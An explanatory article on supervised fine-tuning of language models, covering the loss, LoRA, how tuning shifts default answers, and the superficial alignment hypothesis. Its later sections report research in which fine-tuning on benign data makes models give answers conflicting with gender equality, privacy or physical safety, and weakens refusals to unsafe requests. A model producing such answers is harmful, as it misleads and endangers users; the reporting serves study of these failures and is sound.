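# Supervised Fine-Tuning of Language Models: Control of Behaviour and Its Effect on Output Quality

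## What supervised fine-tuning does and what output quality means

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers to prompts, so that the model gives answers of that kind by default. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant, and to set the assistant's tone, length or format. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as the first stage of many pipelines, before reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers disagree about whether SFT also makes the answers worse, partly because they measure quality in several ways, and one measure can improve while another declines.

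### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given all the tokens before it. For example, an answer made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.2. A long answer usually has a very small probability.

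Pretraining sets these probabilities. The developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its fully open Olmo 3 family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue almost any sort of text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

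A base model does not always answer the question in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example "What is the capital of France?" On a web page, the next word might be "Paris", or it might begin another quiz question or a list of options, and a base model spreads its probability over all of these. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces many of the faults of early language models to the difference between predicting the next token of a web page and following a user's instructions.

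To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. Unlike fine-tuning, temperature does not change the model's weights, so anyone running the model can change it from one request to the next.

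### What the loss rewards

SFT keeps the procedure of pretraining and changes the text. The training data are now pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y, and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the one pretraining already used. According to Lambert, the one difference is that developers mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the answer count. The loss is

L = −E[log p(y|x)]

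where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer and E is the average over the training pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, one at 0.01 adds 4.6, and one close to 1 adds almost nothing. The largest gains therefore come from tokens in the examples that the model found improbable.

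*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same thing as a target distribution that assigns, at each position, probability 1 to the token in the example and 0 to every other token. An equally good paraphrase therefore gets no credit, and a demonstration with a mistake counts as much as a correct one. The formula does not measure truth or usefulness, which affect training only through the choice of examples.

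Over many examples the loss can also be read as a distance between two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of log(P/Q). Suppose that 90% of the example answers to some type of prompt are short and 10% are long, while the model gives each kind a probability of 50%. The divergence from the data to the model is

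0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

and it reaches zero only when the model also produces 90% short answers and 10% long ones. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, set out, the cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends on the data alone, so minimising one minimises the other. In principle, then, SFT pulls the model towards the proportions found in the examples, and it penalises overshooting them. A model that gave short answers 99.9% of the time would be about as far from these data (0.37 again) as the model that split them evenly.

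The order of the two distributions matters. If the average runs over the model's own answers instead, the 99.9% model is 0.10 away from the data, while the evenly split one is 0.51 away. Measured this way, a model can drop a rare kind of answer altogether and still be close to the data. Lambert links SFT to averaging over the data, and reinforcement learning to averaging over the model's answers.

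### Preference training and reinforcement learning

In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Xie and colleagues point out that DPO acts only on the gap between these two probabilities, so unlike SFT, it does not tend to match how often each kind of answer occurs in the data.

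Reinforcement learning (RL) needs prompts but no example answers. The model samples its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes SFT as maximising the log-probability of the answers in the dataset, and RL as maximising the expected reward of the model's own answers. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model trained to predict human preferences. For OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues first used SFT to train GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labellers, with about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of outputs, and finally ran RL against that reward model.

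On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. RL uses them by design, but SFT can also use them if the developer samples answers, keeps the good ones and trains on those. The source of the answers can determine whether SFT helps. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.09% when it was trained on the dataset's own solutions, but rose to 94.62% when it was trained on correct solutions it had written itself.

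### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a d × m weight matrix W, *LoRA* (2021) gives the tuned matrix as W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × m, and r is far smaller than d or m. If d and m are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

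LoRA learns from training examples nearly as well as full fine-tuning. In 72 matched comparisons, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that full fine-tuning's loss on held-out examples was never higher than LoRA's, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, the documentation of a commercial fine-tuning service, reports that the two methods perform equally on small and medium-sized datasets but that LoRA does worse on larger ones. Earlier work had also concluded that LoRA disturbs a model's other abilities less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) could reproduce that result only by comparing the methods at the single learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) that was best for learning the new task. When lower learning rates were allowed, full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA at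 both learning the new task and preserving other abilities. Experiments that compare forgetting under the two methods should therefore try several learning rates.

### Why released models are poor evidence about SFT

Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to answer requests, have nearly always had more than SFT, although the name suggests SFT alone. Xie and colleagues note that almost all modern language models go through RL as their last stage. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before it answers, went through SFT, DPO and RL in turn. A comparison between a base model and the released assistant therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages. For instance, "aligned" in the title of *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) can refer to models that have been through all of them.

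Isolating the effect of SFT requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from directly after that stage. Not all developers release one. *Represented but misread* (2026) could follow OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 stage by stage, but for Qwen3 8B it had only the base and final models. Olmo 3 is especially useful because its developers also released "RL-Zero" versions, which were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints for this kind of comparison.

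Even these checkpoints do not perfectly isolate the effect of SFT. SFT for the conversational version, Olmo 3 Instruct, started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, so the step from base to Instruct-SFT contains two rounds of fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a 100-billion-token "midtraining" stage before post-training. Such a base model has already been trained on many examples of assistants answering questions, which probably makes the measured effect of SFT smaller than it would be on a model trained only on web text.

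### Five meanings of quality

**Accuracy on tasks outside the training data.** Forgetting is a fall in performance on tasks the model could do before fine-tuning, such as arithmetic for a model fine-tuned on customer-service replies. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They saw the losses during the RL stage and greatly reduced them by mixing in updates on pretraining text, so the result is weak evidence about SFT.

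**Truthfulness** means avoiding false statements. It differs from accuracy because a model that replies "I don't know" has said nothing false but has not answered the question. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on those public tests, but it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that test for false claims. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

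**Variety** is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, in wording or in substance. A model that gives the same excellent poem to everyone who asks has no variety, but a reader would have to see more than one answer to notice. A large fall in variety is called diversity collapse.

**The average answer** is measured by the expected score of one sampled answer, which is what matters to a user who asks once. On problems with a right answer, the expected score is the probability p that a sample is correct. For open-ended requests, researchers often ask people to choose between two models' outputs. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

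**The best of many answers** is the expected score of the best among k samples. It matters wherever someone can generate many attempts and pick out a good one, as with programs that can be run against tests or drafts that an editor will read. For problems with a right answer the standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. *Beyond pass@k* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, defines it as the expected maximum over k samples, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula for a single problem and independent samples:

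pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of 16 succeeds about 81% of the time. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over its problems, so a model can give better answers on average but do worse when only the best of k answers counts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Model A solves each with probability 0.1, while model B always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, model A scores 10% and model B scores 50%. With 16 attempts, model A scores about 81% and model B still scores 50%.

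Since p is unknown, researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that a random selection of k from the 200 would include at least one correct program. Putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased estimate. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. A version trained further on correct, self-contained functions reached 37.7% and 77.5%, so more training on examples can raise both figures.

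Those higher numbers apply only if something can recognise the correct program. When Chen and colleagues chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100, without running the tests, the further-trained version solved 44.5% of the problems instead of 77.5%. The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct program. Comparing two models at one fixed temperature can therefore favour either of them.

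Reports that fine-tuning "hurts quality" and reports that it does no harm may refer to different measures, so we need to ask which of the five supervised fine-tuning raises and which it lowers.

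## How fine-tuning replaces a model's default answers

Supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower quality only by changing which answers a model gives. A model's default answer is the kind of answer it is most likely to give to a prompt with no special instructions. The default is a kind of answer because a single wording of a long answer is rarely likely, but a group of wordings, such as all refusals or all numbered lists, can be.

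A model can give answers other than its default if prompted well. An assistant asked to describe a kettle may write three cheerful paragraphs by default, but one dry sentence if the user asks for that. The ability to describe the kettle accurately is separate from the default, because the model can use it in either kind of answer. A poor score on plain prompts shows that the default is poor, but it shows that an ability is missing only if better prompts and repeated attempts also fail.

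### A worked example

Suppose a model can open its answer to a school arithmetic problem in three ways. It states a number immediately with probability 0.70, repeats the question with probability 0.25, and starts working step by step with probability 0.05. The training example works step by step.

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is its slope with respect to each logit, is simply p − t. Here p is the current probability and t is the target, which is 1 for the opening in the example and 0 for the others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. With a step size of 1, the first logit falls by 0.70, the second falls by 0.25, and the third rises by 0.95. Repeating the update gives these probabilities:

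| | States a number | Repeats the question | Works step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After one step | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| After two steps | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| After three steps | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

After two steps the model has a new default. Each update lowers the logit of every opening that the example does not contain, in proportion to its current probability and regardless of its merit. The numbers would be the same if repeating the question led to the best answers of all. (The probability of that opening rises briefly, from 0.25 to 0.29, because the first opening's logit falls further. Then it declines too.)

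In a real model, training changes the weights rather than the logits, and usually in much smaller steps. All prompts share the same weights, so an update on one arithmetic problem also shifts how the model opens its answers to other arithmetic problems. This is why a limited set of examples can change a default in general, but the change can also spread to prompts where nobody wanted it.

### Why a new opening redirects the rest

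Because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, a new opening changes what follows, even if the continuations from each opening stay exactly as they were. Suppose that the model reaches the right result 20% of the time when it states a number straight away, 30% when it repeats the question, and 60% when it works step by step. Before training, its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 24.5%

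and after two steps it is about 40%. The model has learned no arithmetic. It just starts more often in the way that works. If working step by step had succeeded only 10% of the time, the same two updates would have lowered accuracy from 22% to about 18%.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured this effect in real models, although for reinforcement learning rather than SFT. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with RL on mathematics. They had the base model write answers, but drew the next token from the RL version wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, substituting an average of 38 tokens per answer (about 4% of the text) raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the RL version. Substituting 29 base-model tokens per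 answer into the RL version's output lowered its accuracy to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens were plausible in context, and many would have looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

### Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured where tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They gave 1,000 prompts to Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant tuned with both SFT and RL, and recorded its answers, taking the most probable token at every position. For each position, they then gave the base model, Llama-2-7b, the prompt and the preceding part of the answer, and checked where the assistant's token ranked among the base model's predictions for the next token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

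On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. In two models tuned with SFT alone, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7b-Instruct, between 5% and 7% of positions were shifted. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or belonged to apologies and refusals. Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were mostly unshifted. The shifts also came early in the answers. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's chosen token was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end of an answer the base model could give that token a probability close to 1.

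Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining and tuning teaches mainly style and format. But their procedure makes the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone, because the base model is always continuing text that the assistant wrote. Once the assistant has begun a numbered list, the base model will probably continue it. The ranking also hides differences in confidence. A token can rank first in both models with probability 0.4 in one and 0.99 in the other, a difference that would be noticeable across several sampled answers. The counts do show that the base model usually ranks the assistant's next token first when the assistant has written everything before it.

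### Changing the default with a prompt

If tuning mainly changes how an answer begins and how it is laid out, a prompt might have the same effect. Without such a prompt, base models often repeat the question, invent further questions, add background without answering, or answer badly. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful and careful assistant and then gives three questions with carefully styled answers. They used GPT-4 to rate answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT to score the safety of answers to 200 harmful instructions.

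With a bare question-and-answer template, Llama-2-7b averaged 2.90. Examples in a plain style raised the score to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the 4.47 of Llama-2-7b-chat. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. It scored 4.63 with Mistral-7b, against 4.44 for Mistral-7b-Instruct, and 4.74 with Llama-2-70b, against 4.67 for Llama-2-70b-chat. Those leads are small, and an AI judge may reward the polished style that URIAL demonstrates, though human annotators agreed with 87.8% of its pairwise judgements. A preference for style is less likely to explain the much larger rise from 2.90 to 4.33. Since URIAL does not change the weights, the base model must already have been capable of answers much better than its default ones. Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

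Fine-tuning makes a new behaviour hold without a prompt, which would otherwise have to accompany every request. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, tested a method between the two. They found that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at the positions where tuning changes it. On school mathematics problems, when the top token of Llama-2-70b had a probability below 0.1, it differed from the tuned version's top token more than 90% of the time. In their method, a large base model writes the answer, and a much smaller tuned model supplies the next word whenever the base model's top probability falls below a threshold. The small model contributes only about 10% of the tokens.

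One of their problems says that 39 girls and 4 boys tried out for a basketball team and 26 were called back, and asks how many did not make the cut. Llama-2-70b alone answered 21. After a smaller chat model had inserted "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, Llama-2-70b worked through the steps and reached 17, the correct number. Across 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Fei and colleagues report these average scores, in per cent:

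| Model family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large tuned model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

The reported results use the threshold that worked best for each model family, which slightly overstates the method's performance, and the large tuned Gemma-2 still scored higher. Even so, the base models' low scores clearly understated what those models could do. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the large Gemma-2 base model got 6.7% right and the small tuned one got 4.7%, but together they got 86%.

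A tuned default can also be worse than the one it replaced. In another task, the model reads about people who either flip a coin or leave it alone, and must say which way up it ends. The large tuned models tended to reply that the chance was 50%, apparently because that answer usually goes with the word "coin". Llama-2-70b-chat got 38.3% right, compared with 47.7% for its base model and 57.4% with nudging.

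### SFT changes more tokens than reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, repeated Lin and colleagues' count after training models on reasoning problems made from programming-contest solutions. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After GRPO, a common RL method, the shares were 95.1%, 4.8% and 0.2%. The words that shifted most after SFT included "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which suggests that the models had picked up the training texts' phrasing as well as their reasoning. The few words that shifted after GRPO were more often ones like "count" and "sum". The starting models, Qwen3 and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had already been through post-training, so the counts measure a change from one tuned default to another.

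*Sparse but Critical* began with a true base model and found the same pattern. One RL recipe left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and a stricter recipe did so at more than 98%. SFT changed far more positions. Its changes were largest near the start, as Lin and colleagues had found, but continued through the whole answer. Much of this difference probably comes from the source of the training answers. RL reinforces the model's own samples, which were already fairly probable, while SFT usually trains the model to copy wording from elsewhere, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

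### How few examples can change a default

In an early demonstration, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) set out to change how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive subjects, using only 80 examples. They wrote down a position on each subject, for instance that the model should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy beauty standards. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions, in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy of the questions covered broad topics such as history, science and government policy. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", concerned subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly.

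The test used only new questions on the weak subjects. Human raters scored how well each answer fitted the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals at every size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the improvement grew with size. They were also less toxic by an automatic measure. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies of GPT-3 on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These copies were less toxic than the originals but more toxic than the values-trained models, so some of the reduction came from training on clean prose of any kind. On most tests of ability, the largest values-trained model's accuracy was within 1% of the original's.

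Eighty examples are too few to teach a model much about ethics or society. More likely, GPT-3 could already write such measured answers and the training made them more probable. That would also explain why the larger models, with more to draw on, improved more. When Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete sentences about social groups, the fine-tuned ones produced fewer slurs but also made some new, unplanned associations, such as "Tomboy" for women.

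### Defaults that spread too far

Fine-tuning a model on answers that are acceptable in one setting can lead it to give similar answers in a related setting where they are wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families on separate sets of 1,000 acceptable answers. One set recommended choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, where this is normal practice. They then asked the models about people, for example in the workplace, and had another model judge the answers. The share of misaligned answers, meaning here those that conflicted with gender equality, rose from between 0.6% and 3.4% before fine-tuning to between 29.2% and 51.1% afterwards.

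A second training set encouraged keeping and sharing research data, and raised the rate of misaligned answers about users' private data from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A third gave factual descriptions of dangerous acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs. On questions about people's physical safety, it raised the rate from under 7% to 17–18% in the Qwen models, and by about six percentage points in the Llama models, which had started above 20%. The damage was narrow enough that scores on broad alignment tests hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed it.

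Bakman and colleagues traced the spread to how the network represents questions. The model represents a question as a list of numbers, h, which each layer transforms using its weights, W. In the simplest case, the layer outputs hW. If training changes W by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so questions with similar h undergo similar changes. Before training, the representations of the questions about animals and about people were almost as similar as those of two questions from the same training set. When the researchers made the two groups less alike during training, by subtracting the average representation of the test questions, misalignment fell substantially in most cases, and the models still learned the training answers. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone, because reducing the supposed cause also reduced the effect.

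General safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. When the affected subject was privacy, adding just 50 good answers about it returned misalignment to its original level. Putting good examples in the prompt, without further training, removed nearly all the misalignment in most cases, so the model could still produce its earlier behaviour in those cases. This may not be true of suppressed behaviour in general. Both remedies require the developer to know which subject will be affected.

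The test questions in these experiments were designed to resemble the training questions, so the high rates show what can happen rather than what usually does. Rewording the questions lowered the rates, but not to their original levels. Bakman and colleagues also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. They selected 391 examples in which the answer is one option from a list, such as which vehicle to avoid if you do not want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people, such as which applicants to avoid hiring, than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

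Safe behaviour is partly a default. An assistant refuses to help with a crime because its tuning made refusal the most probable reply, and earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken this tendency to refuse. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) reported more mixed results in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, only the smallest model, with one billion parameters, was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two 8-billion-parameter models were about as harmful as before, and the 4-billion-parameter model was less harmful.

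Part of the apparent harm was a measurement error. Two of the datasets called for answers of a single letter or word, and this format became a default that spread to other requests. After training on these datasets, the Qwen models often replied to unsafe requests with one meaningless letter. The automatic judge, Llama Guard, classed many of these replies as unsafe, although they contained no harmful help. The models no longer responded sensibly to such requests by default, which is a real fault but a different one from complying with them. Studies that report a loss of safety after fine-tuning on short, fixed formats therefore need someone to read the answers.

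### Defaults that do not change

Fine-tuning can also fail to change a model's answers. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo 2 families until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on the training examples. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the examples.

Xue and colleagues turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option alongside plausible wrong answers. They counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the correct option in fewer than 20% of repeated runs. This method allows for answers in different words, but it does not measure which answer the model gives by default. A model might write the trained answer to an open question and still choose the wrong option from a list, particularly if its training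 contained no such lists. The 15.3% is therefore best read as a rough sign that low average loss can hide many failures, not as the share of prompts on which the model kept its old default.

Xue and colleagues propose five causes:

- The base model lacks knowledge that the example depends on.
- The example contradicts something the base model holds with confidence.
- Examples in the training data contradict one another.
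- Later examples overwrite earlier ones.
- The model sees too little of a rare or complicated pattern.

The loss itself can keep a new answer from becoming the default. SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in the data, so two contradictory answers that appear equally often cannot both become the default, and at least one will seem poorly learned however long training lasts. A new answer also takes longer to learn when the model starts out confident in another one. In a version of the worked example with a single rival opening, a new opening that starts at a probability of 5% passes 50% after two steps, while one that starts at 0.1% needs four. If the data contain only a few examples of the new answer, training may end before it takes over.

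To test the causes, Xue and colleagues applied a remedy for each. Keeping contradictory examples out of the same training batch raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Shuffling the data and repeating neglected parts added 1.2 to 1.5 points, and adjusting the length of training to each dataset added just under 2. The largest gains, between 9.4 and 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial benchmarks, came from further pretraining on documents about the missing facts, followed by the same SFT as before. Extra passes through the SFT data alone gave only marginal improvements in those fields. The further pretraining might have raised the scores even without the SFT examples, since it taught the models about the benchmarks' subjects. But the small gains from extra passes suggest that repetition is a poor remedy when the model lacks the knowledge behind the answer.

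## Whether fine-tuning teaches style or knowledge

Xue and colleagues' gains from further pretraining fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their word for training a model as an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A subdistribution of formats is one part of the range of text a base model can write, such as text that reads like a helpful reply.

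### LIMA's 1,000 examples

If alignment is mostly a matter of format, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of the examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the prompts widely but kept the answers in one style.

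Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

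The study shows that 1,000 good examples can produce an assistant that people like. It is much weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning teaches knowledge, because the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred and nobody measured how many facts the model could recall before and after training.

### Testing the argument

Later writers added further support for the hypothesis, and the full argument runs roughly as follows:

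- A few examples are enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.
- Training needs to change only a small share of the weights.
- A prompt can have the same effect with no training at all.
- Fine-tuning therefore leaves the model's knowledge and abilities as they were.

Whether a few examples are enough depends on the task. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, and was still rising at the largest training sets, which had between 2,700 and 15,000 examples. In mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

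They then trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version's answer on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics version's on 0.24%. A judge can evidently choose a chatty wrong answer over a terse correct one, so preference results like LIMA's are a poor test of ability.

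However, rising accuracy does not prove that the ability was new. In the previous section's worked example, accuracy rose because the model more often began in a way that already worked. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this, writing that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Their results do show that a hundred or a thousand examples do not bring out everything fine-tuning can.

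In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of a Llama-2 base model except its output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score for each token, and trained that layer to reproduce the predictions of Llama-2-chat. Training only this layer can change which words the model is likely to produce, but not how it processes the preceding text.

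For the 7-billion-parameter model, the new output layer eliminated toxic and unsafe answers on two tests, as full alignment did. It raised the share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 34% to 66%, close to Llama-2-chat's 68%. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, but the chat model reached 23.0%. In one problem the modified model set out the steps as an assistant would, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. Some of the remaining gap may come from reinforcement learning, which the chat model had been through as well as SFT.

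Prompting did less well on the same mathematics test. URIAL, the fixed prompt that nearly matched tuned models on ordinary instructions, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 3.7% to 4.9%. It raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 6.6% to 17.7%, compared with 32.4% for the chat version.

Even if all three premises held, the conclusion would not follow, because the premises are about how easily a developer can obtain a new behaviour and the conclusion is about how training affects the rest of the model. Training that changes few weights or uses few examples could still make the model worse at recalling facts. Only testing recall before and after training can show whether it does.

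### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They restate the hypothesis using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a task T, such as solving school mathematics problems, they define the complexity of reaching a score δ as

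C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The complexity of a task, C(T_δ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it on average. A program that solved 90% of the problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English, plan and calculate. If the program can also use a model's weights, θ, it may need only a few lines. The length of the shortest such program is C(T_δ | θ), and the difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program with access to a pretrained model can reach a high score.

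No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or a set of LoRA weights, and counted everything except standard software libraries towards the length. None of the pretrained models got more than 29.6% right on GSM8K unaided. The largest Olmo 3 model reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. Much longer programs hardly improved the score. Prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle, and LoRA weights at the longest.

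The number of examples, the number of weights and the success of prompts all limit the same quantity, so they are not three independent reasons to believe the hypothesis. LIMA's success is also compatible with the power-law curves, because a few hundred bytes can be enough for most of the available performance, while the last few points require far more. For the small model SmolLM3, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

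The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The GSM8K training data take up about 30 million bits, while SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights. Full fine-tuning on those data may alter every weight, but it adds far less than one bit of information per weight.

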